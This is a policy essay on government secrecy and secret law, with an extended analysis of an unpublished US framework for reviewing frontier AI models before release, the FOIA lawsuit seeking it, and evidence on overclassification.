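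### Delayed release, sunset clauses and statistics

According to Mokrosinska, citizens can withdraw the authority behind state secrecy. But they have little basis for doing so if they never learn how officials used it. For example, citizens who approved secret hacking tests in 2026 might not know in 2036 whether the tests had found any problems.

The obvious remedy is to publish the details later, as Gutmann and Thompson's condition requires. Jeremy Bentham argued for this in the nineteenth century, on the grounds that the harm from publishing a secret eventually ends but the benefits of publicity never do. He acknowledged that defence and foreign relations hardly seemed to allow a time limit, which is a problem because so many state secrets concern one or the other.

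Sagar describes other ways delayed release can fail. Officials can destroy documents, as they did during the Iran-Contra affair. The executive usually judges whether a document has become harmless, so it can keep postponing publication. A change of president may not help. Shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due to become public, George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones. Historians expected Reagan's papers to contain material about Iran-Contra and senior members of Bush's administration.

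Even publication on schedule may come too late, since it can show citizens who did wrong but gives them little opportunity to put things right. This is a particular problem for AI, because a decision about today's models will be long out of date after the usual American wait of 10 years.

Some AI secrets lose their sensitivity quickly. A regulator could publish its hacking test questions when it retires them, provided that software companies have fixed the flaws involved. If the law required publication at that point, officials couldn't choose the date to suit themselves. The same schedule wouldn't work for instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen, which might be usable for decades. The prospect of later release may also improve officials' conduct beforehand. Luban thought the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity was to make it more likely that they would face it.

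A sunset clause ends a legal power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Delayed release lets citizens learn what happened under a policy, but a sunset clause makes their representatives decide again whether to have the policy. Supporters of secrecy then have to find a majority to keep it, whereas without the clause its opponents would have to find one to end it.

Legislators may know no more about a secret power when they vote to renew it than when they first approved it. US Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, for example, defended the government's warrantless surveillance by saying that it had been "extremely helpful" against terrorism but that he couldn't give public examples because the programme was classified. A claim like that gives legislators little help in deciding how to vote. If the power to keep test questions secret lasted four years, the regulator could, before the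 renewal vote, publish the questions it had used in the first two years.

Statistics can appear much sooner, because totals usually reveal little about the contents of a secret. They are also easy to misread. Sagar observes that a large number of government secrets doesn't show that there are too many, since all of them may be necessary. Likewise, if a regulator reported that two of the 30 models it tested had failed, most of the models might be safe, or the test might have been too easy. The regulator could more usefully count the models that passed and later turned out to have the dangerous ability, or the times an outside reviewer found that it had withheld information that the law didn't allow it to withhold. There are so few frontier developers that reporting one failure in a quarter might identify the company, so some figures might have to be annual.

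### What a confidential AI regime would need

For citizens to have authorised the secrecy in a meaningful sense, a confidential AI regime would need at least the following:

- A public law that names each category of information the regulator may withhold and gives the reason. The categories should be narrow enough to leave out some things that officials would rather hide.
- Rules and thresholds that every developer expected to follow them can read. The test questions can stay secret.
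- Stated limits on what officials may do with the secret information.
- Overseers with differing interests who can check whether officials respect those limits, and whose own files eventually become public.
- A date or event, fixed by law, at which each kind of secret becomes public. Any extension should need the agreement of somebody outside the regulator.
- A sunset clause on the power to keep each category secret, with statistics and some of the old secrets published before the vote on renewal.

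## Secret law: binding rules that are not published

Most American secret law consists of instructions to officials, or official interpretations of public statutes, that officials follow but the public has never seen. It is usually less blatant than fining drivers under a speed limit that only the police know, which few people would defend.

*Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (Rudesill, 2015) looks for secret law in all three branches of the US government. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Rudesill defines secret law as legal authorities that require compliance but that the government has classified or otherwise withheld from the public. *The New Era of Secret Law* (Goitein, 2016), a Brennan Center report, counts a government statement as law if officials treat it as binding and it sets a standard for future conduct, even if it applies to only a handful of people. The statement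 is secret if the public can't read it, even if some legislators or judges can.

### What exactly is secret

Suppose a published statute lets the police demand hotel guest lists that are "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government could then keep any of four things secret:

- A fact. The police know that a certain suspect travels on a false passport.
- An application of the public rule. The police demanded one hotel's guest list last Tuesday. Anybody who has read the statute knows that they sometimes do this.
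- An interpretation of the public rule. Government lawyers decide that every guest list in the country is relevant, because the suspect might have stayed anywhere. The words of the statute haven't changed, but few readers would guess what they now permit.
- A rule. An unpublished directive lets the police search the rooms as well, which nobody could learn from the statute.

Only the secret interpretation and the secret rule are secret law, but an interpretation can be hard to distinguish from an application. If a judge secretly approves a demand for every guest list in the country, her order looks like an application, but she must have read "relevant" in a new way to approve it. One test is whether the same answer will also settle the next case.

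Goitein argues that secret law is worse than secret applications of published law, which can also hide abuses, because law lasts longer and covers more cases. An ill-judged reading of a statute can authorise raids for years, while a single ill-judged raid is over in a day. She also doubts that a government would run an official programme in breach of published law without first writing a secret legal justification. In Senate testimony, the constitutional scholar Heidi Kitrosser (2008) similarly argued that the US Constitution lets the executive keep secrets, but only within policies that are themselves public and open to revision.

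### Whether an unpublished rule is law at all

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that a ruler who doesn't publish a rule has failed to make law. He knew that most citizens never read statutes, but he thought they were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred read them, because otherwise nobody could criticise the rules or check whether officials were following them.

Christopher Kutz, whom Goitein quotes, denies that citizens can authorise policies they don't know about. He also gives a more personal reason to object to secret law. For Kutz, law is how the members of a society settle who they are and what they stand for. A citizen who will never interrogate anyone or be interrogated still has a stake in whether her state permits torture. If the rule is secret, she can't tell whether she agrees with her state, and Kutz says that this "severs me from membership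 in my state".

This would explain why it isn't enough for officials to know the rules that bind them. But the argument is much stronger for some rules than others. A secret rule about torture might well estrange people from their country, while a secret pass mark for a software test probably wouldn't.

In *Secret Law Revisited*, Benjamin Nelson (2019) also distinguishes secret law from law that is merely obscure, such as a clause deep in the tax code. Law that is deliberately obscured is harder to classify. According to the jurist William Blackstone, the Roman emperor Caligula wrote his laws in tiny letters and hung them on high pillars to trap people more easily.

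### How much secret law there is

For much of American history, laws went unpublished mostly because the government was disorganised. In the early twentieth century, it took several cases to the Supreme Court under laws or regulations that didn't exist or that it had revoked. Deliberate concealment became systematic only after the Second World War. As Rudesill wrote for Just Security, Congress started making secret law after the scandals of the 1970s to rein in the security agencies. It put detailed instructions in classified annexes, which are secret parts of public documents, and gave them legal force through the public statutes.

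The executive branch makes secret law too. The Office of Legal Counsel, part of the Justice Department, tells the rest of the executive what the law means, and its answer is binding unless a court disagrees. Presidents also issue national security directives with the same legal force as executive orders. Goitein assembled these counts from public records, interviews and FOIA requests:

| Kind of law | What Goitein reports |
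|---|---|
| Statutory provisions giving force to classified text, since the late 1970s | 124 provisions in 68 statutes (Rudesill's count) |
| Office of Legal Counsel opinions, 1998–2013 | At least 135 classified, or 20% |
| Presidential national security directives, 1989–2016 | About 16% public when issued, averaged across four presidents |
| International agreements, 2004–2014 | 807 secret, or 42% |
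| Significant opinions of the surveillance court, mid-2003 to mid-2013 | 25 to 30 still classified in 2016; at most 19 released |

Goitein doesn't claim that the counts are complete, since agencies don't keep track of their own secrecy. The figure for the Office of Legal Counsel is a minimum, because she assumed that lists overlapped wherever the office couldn't tell her whether they did. A count also doesn't measure how much each item matters. In *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* (2016), a summary of his research, Rudesill notes that most of the 124 provisions concern funding for intelligence programmes, although some clearly affect civil liberties.

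Intelligence agencies can publish even their rules about spying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, had published all its top-level directives by July 2016. The CIA, by contrast, had published nine final rules in the official register since 1994, none about its core work.

### The secret meaning of "relevant"

The best-known secret interpretation of a law is that of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the 2001 counterterrorism law. Section 215 let the government obtain business records from companies if it could show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) that the records were relevant to an authorised terrorism investigation. A reader might have expected this to cover a suspect's phone records, and perhaps those of the people he called.

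In May 2006 the court let the NSA collect the phone records of nearly every American. These records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. The government argued that the whole set was relevant because records of terrorists' calls were somewhere in it. This reasoning, the same as in the hotel example, would make almost any large set of records relevant to almost any investigation.

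The court didn't write an opinion explaining this until 2013. For seven years, the secret interpretation existed only in a series of secret applications, so even an overseer with access to the orders would have had no judicial reasoning to examine.

Congress renewed the Patriot Act twice during those years. The intelligence and judiciary committees could see some of the court's work, but many members voted without knowing how the court had interpreted the law. Senator Ron Wyden, who couldn't reveal that interpretation, warned the Senate in 2011 that it was "almost as if there were two Patriot Acts", and that many members hadn't read the one that mattered.

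Edward Snowden's leak in 2013 made the programme public, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that Section 215 didn't authorise bulk collection. The statute required records to be relevant to an authorised investigation, and the judges took this to mean a particular inquiry, so it didn't cover records stockpiled for possible use in a future one.

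The government also argued that Congress had adopted the broad reading by renewing the law. Courts often presume that legislators who re-enact a statute know how judges have interpreted it. The Second Circuit refused to make that presumption because many members of Congress and the entire public had been unaware of the programme. The court didn't decide whether the programme was constitutional, and let collection continue while Congress debated what to do.

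In June 2015 Congress let the provision lapse for two days and then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection. Phone companies now keep the records, and the government needs some suspicion of terrorist activity before it can search those of a particular American.

Goitein treats this as proof that secrecy had kept the public from getting what it wanted. That is probably right about 2013, but less certain about 2006, when the attacks of September 2001 were more recent and Congress might have approved the programme openly. At least some judges also thought the reading was defensible, since the FISA court stood by it in opinions published after the leak. But before the leak, hardly anybody both knew about the reading and had a motive to argue against it. The phone companies could challenge the court's orders, but had little incentive to do so.

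### The interrogation memos

Officials can create secret law without a court. In memos written in 2002, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president, as commander in chief, wasn't bound by the laws against torture. It also advised that inflicting pain was torture only if the pain was as intense as that of a serious injury such as organ failure. The White House told the office not to show the memos to the State Department, which would have objected strongly. The public learned of them in June 2004, when the *Washington Post* described one.

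The memos were more than legal advice because they gave the people who relied on them protection from prosecution. Michael Mukasey, a later attorney general, said that the Justice Department couldn't prosecute someone for acting in reliance on such an opinion, and CIA officers called part of one memo a "golden shield". In practice, a few lawyers had suspended part of the criminal law for as long as the memos stood. In the Los Angeles Times' *Government in secret*, Senator Russ Feingold complained in May 2008 that the administration was only then letting selected members of Congress read its opinions on interrogation.

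### Working law and its limits

American law has a remedy for secret law, at least on paper. FOIA requires agencies to publish their general rules and interpretations of the law. But it lets them withhold drafts and recommendations so that officials can argue frankly before they decide. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court had to decide which agency documents counted as deliberation and which counted as law.

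The retailer Sears, Roebuck had asked the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labour law, for memos in which the Board's lawyers explained whether to bring a complaint against an employer or a union. The court held that a memo closing a case was final, so the Board had to release it. The Board could withhold a memo telling staff to file a complaint, because that memo only began a process that the Board would finish later. In general, an agency may keep its deliberations private but not its "working law", meaning the rules and interpretations it actually applies.

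Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel look like working law, since the office indexes them, treats them as precedents and seldom reverses them. But some courts regard them as advice. The federal appeals court in Washington, for example, held that an opinion concerning the FBI wasn't the bureau's working law unless the bureau had adopted it, because the office couldn't make FBI policy. Goitein thinks this confuses the FBI's decision about what to do with the Justice Department's earlier decision about what the law allows.

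Classification is a bigger obstacle because FOIA separately exempts properly classified records. The Second Circuit has held that the government may withhold a classified opinion even if it is working law. FOIA also doesn't apply to Congress or the courts, so no one could have used it to make the FISA court release its interpretation of Section 215.

The USA Freedom Act partly filled that gap. The Director of National Intelligence must now review every FISA court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law, and make it public as far as practicable. The director may black out passages or, where national security requires it, publish only a summary. Executive officials decide which interpretations are significant, which is worrying given how they once interpreted "relevant". Still, by 2016 they had released every opinion since June 2015 that they considered significant. By then,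 88 of the court's orders and opinions had become public since 2013, compared with five in the previous 35 years. Once judges expected publication, they began to write opinions so that the legal reasoning could be separated from the sensitive facts.

### Testing the case for publication

The most familiar argument against secret law is that people need fair notice of the rules they must obey. This argument is decisive against a hidden speed limit, but it fits Section 215 less well because that law imposed no duties on ordinary callers. The law professor Milton Regan extends the argument to privacy, according to a book roundtable in the Texas National Security Review. He argues that a person who thinks she is speaking in private may lose fundamental rights because of a surveillance law she couldn't have known about. That is a real injury, but the harm is lost privacy more than punishment without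 warning.

The argument from error applies even to rules that bind only officials. Any of about 670 trial judges and 13 appeals courts may interpret an ordinary federal statute, and they can read one another's opinions and hear from both sides. The FISA court usually heard from the government alone. Officials can still correct secret law. Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003, found the interrogation memos badly reasoned and withdrew two of them. He could do this because his predecessors had written their reasons down. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), in the Yale Law Journal, argues that giving reasons modestly constrains the executive even when the public can't see them. Goldsmith's discovery supports this, but the correction depended on a change of staff and came after interrogators had relied on the memos.

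Publication also lets legislators know what they are voting on. The Section 215 case counts most strongly against secret law here, because renewals that were supposed to keep the power under control made it look as if legislators had consented to it. Another, less famous example is from 1983, when the public learned of a presidential directive that required officials to take lie-detector tests during leak investigations and some former officials to submit their writings for review. Congress quickly blocked both provisions. Publicity doesn't always end a policy, though. When a separate programme of warrantless wiretapping leaked, Congress wrote much of it into public law.

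Defenders of secret law reply that publishing the rules officials follow can reveal their methods. For years the government refused to publish its reading of Section 215 because terrorists might then avoid the phone. Goitein answers that the rules for bulk collection revealed no more than the published laws on wiretapping, and that nobody has argued for keeping those laws secret. She adds that officials went on praising surveillance programmes after their rules came out. This is some evidence that publication did little harm, but officials have an interest in praising their programmes, and nobody outside government can tell how many suspects changed their habits. She concedes that a very detailed rule could reveal particular targets or operations, but a general reading of the word "relevant" in Section 215 is not that kind of rule.

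They also argue that the government can privately tell the people bound by a rule what it says. This answers the complaint about fair notice if the government tells all of them, but it does not help the legislators who have to renew the rule or the people whose privacy depends on it. Goitein says that the same rule often sets both an official's duty and a citizen's right.

A more practical worry is that officials who have to publish their legal opinions will stop writing them. In 2015 the head of the Office of Legal Counsel said the office already gave most of its advice orally or by email, and that this advice was binding too. Goitein would make advice binding only if somebody writes it down at the time. Officials would then have a reason to ask for a written opinion, since an unwritten one wouldn't protect them from prosecution.

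### Three forms secret AI law could take

The NSA's classified threshold under Executive Order 14409 is already secret law in a weak sense, because officials must use it to decide which models count as covered. Developers have no duty to take part, so the fair-notice problem is mild for now. If Congress made the review compulsory and left the threshold classified, it would determine who had legal duties. Goitein would allow secrecy only where publication was highly likely to lead to death, serious injury or significant economic damage. Publishing a detailed threshold might meet that standard, but publishing a general description of the ability it concerns probably wouldn't.

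A secret interpretation of a term in a public law would be harder to notice. For example, a statute might require developers to test dangerous models before "deployment", while a classified memo from the regulator's lawyers advises that a company hasn't deployed a model if only its own staff and the armed forces use it. The public would think every dangerous model gets tested, and legislators might renew the statute believing the same. The company would know about the exemption but would have no reason to complain.

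Rudesill proposes that secret opinions should always give way to public law as the public understands it. Goitein would forbid secrecy for any interpretation that stretches a term beyond its ordinary meaning. Either rule, if enforced, would exclude the memo on deployment. But lawyers rarely think they are stretching a word, so someone other than the memo's author has to compare it with the statute. Rudesill also suggests "bell ringers", public notices that a new secret opinion exists, so that citizens can ask Congress to look at it.

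An undisclosed waiver would leave the public rule in place while excusing someone from it. American surveillance law has a precedent for this. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed part of an Office of Legal Counsel opinion. According to the opinion, a president who departs from an executive order hasn't violated it but has "modified or waived it", and needn't issue a new order. The president didn't have to tell the public either. Whitehouse and Feingold introduced a bill in 2008 to require public notice, but it never came to a vote.

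On that reasoning, a president could secretly exempt one developer from the testing requirements in a published executive order. Its competitors would keep paying for the tests, and hospitals and banks would buy the untested model believing it had passed. The published rule would then be worse than no rule, because it would give people false confidence.

Much of the remedy would have few drawbacks. Goitein wants every body that makes secret law to publish an index giving the date and general subject of each item. An entry such as "waiver of pre-release testing, March 2027" would let a legislator know which document to ask for without helping anybody attack a computer network.

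## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier AI models

The US government reviews some frontier AI models before their developers release them. The order behind the review, Executive Order 14409, is public, but the government has withheld the framework that explains how the review works, even from a nonprofit that sued for it.

### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the review.

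Under clause (a), the agencies are to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that assesses how good AI models are at hacking and determines the threshold for a covered frontier model. The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" and must consult several other officials. The phrase could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or both. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer might not learn why its model counted as covered.

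Clause (b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to *New AI Executive Order*, a guide for developers by the law firm Jenner & Block, the confidentiality and intellectual-property protections on the government's access will be critical for companies that want to stop their models from spreading further.

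The order gives the government 30 days with a model before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release. The public gets a model after the partners do, and the order doesn't limit how long that gap can last. A model could therefore take months to reach ordinary customers after the government's 30 days end.

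Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it limits only what Section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves any power agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department can still restrict a model under export-control law. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if the review took 45 days.

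The word "classified" applies to the benchmarking process, not the framework. The order doesn't say whether the agencies should publish the framework, and Section 3 doesn't require them to report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the reviewers have too little time. It also notes that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models.

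### What the framework reportedly contains

The agencies met their deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 3 August the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An unnamed official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

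The leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen any details of the framework before a White House briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House went through the framework that day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on the meetings and talked to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit that later sued, summarises their account. The framework covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently doesn't clearly define either standard. Officials from several parts of the administration review each model over 30 days. During the review,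 the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees face restrictions on using it.

If this account is right, the framework contains rules that nobody could have guessed from the order, such as the limits on a company's access to its own model. It also excludes open-source models. This spares small developers a burden, but it means the government doesn't review the models that are hardest to withdraw, since a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

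### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four federal agencies, under FOIA, for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. It asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government had set up under another part of the order. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

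Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group says it wants only the unclassified procedures and terms around the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It argued that the case was urgent because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the information would soon be out of date. Congress also had to decide, possibly by 30 September, whether to extend the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on. Protect Democracy (2026) therefore asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records by that date, with a Vaughn index, a list describing each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists supporting statements, including one from Josh Becker, a California state senator.

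The first records arrived in mid-September, 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also called for publication around the same time, Stan reported.

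The two sides reached an agreement in September, but it didn't produce the framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement. Its letter of 30 October came with a Vaughn index, and Protect Democracy has posted both. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives a detailed account of them. The government found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

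- A seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which includes a discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel.
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in total, that told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. Their dates run from 25 June to 17 September.

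The index made the secret shallower, because outsiders now know the framework's title, date and length. They also know that officials were approving partners by name more than a month before the framework existed. But the government's only record on the legal authority for the review is a draft from before Trump signed the order, and the public can't read the draft or the framework.

The government cited three FOIA exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 protects classified information, Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires agencies to withhold, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and privileged communications.

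Exemption 5 looks like a weak reason to withhold the framework. The framework is finished, and officials have shown it to companies, so it looks more like working law than deliberation. The exemption fits the draft order much better. The letter's claim based on presidential communications is harder to judge without knowing who wrote the framework and for whom.

Exemption 1 could matter more, because it can cover even working law. But it requires proper classification, and in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps somebody classified it later, or only part of it is classified, or the official was imprecise. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't quite match the wording of any of the three classification levels. A judge would probably want an explanation. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions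 when it published its account on 6 November.

### Is the framework secret law?

The main argument for calling the framework secret law is that, like a licensing law, it may determine which company can release a model, when, and to whom. The main arguments against are that participation is voluntary and that the government tells participating developers what the framework contains.

Both arguments concern developers. A hospital or cybersecurity firm that wants early access to a powerful model hasn't volunteered for anything, and it can't find out why a competitor is on the list of trusted partners. About 100 organisations had access in early August, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes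 a hypothetical president who, before an election, secretly approves his own party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other party's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have no way to notice if it did.

The second argument is also incomplete for developers. Semafor pointed out that deciding whether to join would be complicated for a company that missed the briefing. The company would have to decide without knowing the terms.

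Under Goitein's definition, the selection of trusted partners is secret law if officials follow fixed criteria that they treat as binding. If they decide case by case, there may be no rule to publish. De Mooy mainly worries that the review will work this way, with decisions based on relationships and politics. That would hardly be better than secret law, since Congress could at least demand a secret rule and read it.

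### How voluntary the review is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that led the company to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. According to the complaint, the department relied on an export-control power it had never used to control access to an AI model. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 before the department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

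On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the OpenAI case that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry. Anthropic's case had left open the possibility that it was singling out one company. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank and a strong critic of the administration, reaches the same conclusion and calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

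Both episodes came before the framework was finished, so neither shows how it works. The public record also doesn't show that the government punished Anthropic for refusing a review. The known reasons include a dispute over a supposed jailbreak. The think tank concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Even so, although the review is probably voluntary in law, a developer will think hard about refusing it if the government can quickly act against it under a different law. A developer with a great deal of money riding on a launch date has little freedom to refuse. De Mooy thinks developers have probably calculated that they would lose more by resisting than by complying. She also suggests that a company could benefit from taking part by advertising that its model had completed the government's security review.

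### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review frontier models before release. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about the review. The public answers are thin:

| Question | Public answer by early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Hacking ability above a classified threshold; reportedly only closed-source models |
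| How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no public rule on extensions or expiry |
| Who decides who gets early access, and by what criteria? | The government and the developer choose together; no published criteria |
| What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? | No appeal in the order |
| What will the public learn, and when? | No required disclosure |

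De Mooy would have the government publish the categories of ability that trigger a review while keeping the technical tests classified. If the time allowed for a review ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. Each review would end in one of a short list of outcomes, such as "proceed with conditions", and a developer could appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly statistics on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided.

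None of this would tell an attacker much. The detailed written explanation she wants developers to receive may be the hardest item to supply, because explaining why a model failed a hacking test might reveal the test. She allows narrow redactions for national security. She also points out that her list covers only single models, so a review might miss dangers that come from many AI agents working together.

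The White House defends the secrecy in fairly general terms. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, it argues that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold tests, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts it, but argues that the government could still publish its definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. It adds that secrecy may lead people to suspect favouritism when a model passes and retaliation when one fails.

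Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues in the government's defence that it isn't hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The science of AI safety is young, as aviation was in the 1920s, and nobody can really certify a model as safe. On this view, the review is mainly meant to give the government a head start in understanding what new models can do, including for its own hacking operations, which it would want to keep private anyway.

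The framework is only seven pages long, which fits this view because so short a document can't contain much of a testing method. But if it contains so little, publishing it should do little harm, whereas the government now claims that disclosure could do grave damage. The point about hacking operations supports keeping the findings secret, but not the rules for choosing trusted partners. If the review can't show that a model is safe, customers have a strong interest in knowing that before a company tells them its model completed the review.

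The public has also lost a source of information. According to De Mooy, only days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. The Associated Press' account of the centre's silence is consistent with this, but doesn't establish who gave such an instruction or why. The centre's earlier public reports suggest that the government once thought it could safely describe at least some test results.

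### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump called it the Super Intelligence Force, a few days after telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, from 2017 to 2020. He had been Director of National Intelligence for only two months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

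The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. The White House has released few details, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter. The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. This would be a significant change from the voluntary approach of Executive Order 14409.

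The force isn't an outside check on the framework, since its three vice-chairs are all senior federal officials and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director determines which models the review covers. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies have been seeking a larger role in evaluating advanced models. Clayton could therefore end up recommending how much power his own agencies should have.

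The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. One question Conner (2026) raised that day in *The Many Open Questions* was whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework. Some members of Congress want a more durable arrangement. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the new task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

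## Overclassification and what it predicts for AI

The US government says that publishing its seven-page framework for reviewing AI models could do grave damage to national security. Outsiders can't check this claim, but they can look at how often similar claims have turned out to be wrong. The classification system has a reputation for keeping too much secret. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, calls overclassification "rampant" and argues that administrations of both parties have exploited it. The evidence that the government classifies too much is patchier than the system's reputation suggests.

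### What counts as overclassification

The Obama administration's order on classification doesn't define the word. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a small office in the National Archives that supervises the system for the president, has supplied a working definition. As CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) explains, officials have overclassified information if they classified it although it fails at least one of the order's basic standards, such as the need to identify or describe the damage from disclosure. (CIGIE is the council of federal inspectors general.)

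Read literally, this excludes documents marked Top Secret that should have been marked Secret, and documents that deserved protection in 1990 but no longer do. Most critics of overclassification use the term for both.

Officials can overclassify information without a bad motive. At the State Department, an inspector general found a telegram that was marked classified but contained no classified information. Its writer had copied the markings from an earlier telegram and hadn't taken the department's mandatory training.

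Using secrecy to hide wrongdoing is a separate problem from overclassification, and a record can involve either one alone. Suppose a file on an AI hacking test contains prompts that would help an attacker, along with evidence that the regulator faked the result for a favoured company. The prompts belong in a classified file, so an auditor who checks only the markings would find nothing wrong. Overclassification helps wrongdoers because one more secret file attracts little attention among thousands. But the two problems need different remedies, since training might have prevented the mistake with the telegram, while finding a faked result takes an investigator.

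### What appeals and inspections have found

Anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified record for release. If the agency refuses and then rejects an appeal, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the office of the Director of National Intelligence and the president's National Security Adviser. According to ISCAP (2019), the panel ruled on 3,168 documents from 1996 to 2019. It declassified 32% in full and 43% in part, and upheld the agency on the remaining 25%. A panel made up largely of national security officials therefore overruled agencies, at least in part, on three-quarters of the documents.

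The rate has varied widely. In its first few years, the panel released something from 83% of the documents it voted on, according to ISOO. The running total had fallen to 64% by the time the panel had ruled on 1,195 documents, according to FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*. In fiscal year 2019, the panel upheld the agency on 47% of documents. In 2024, it upheld the agency on only 7 of 33, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

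These reversal rates cover only documents that someone chose to appeal. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates the appeals, and experienced researchers presumably pick records they have a good chance of getting released. A reversal may also reflect a document's age rather than an error in the original decision. One of the 2024 cases concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the officials who classified those papers may have been right at the time. A release in part can mean anything from a few lines to most of a document.

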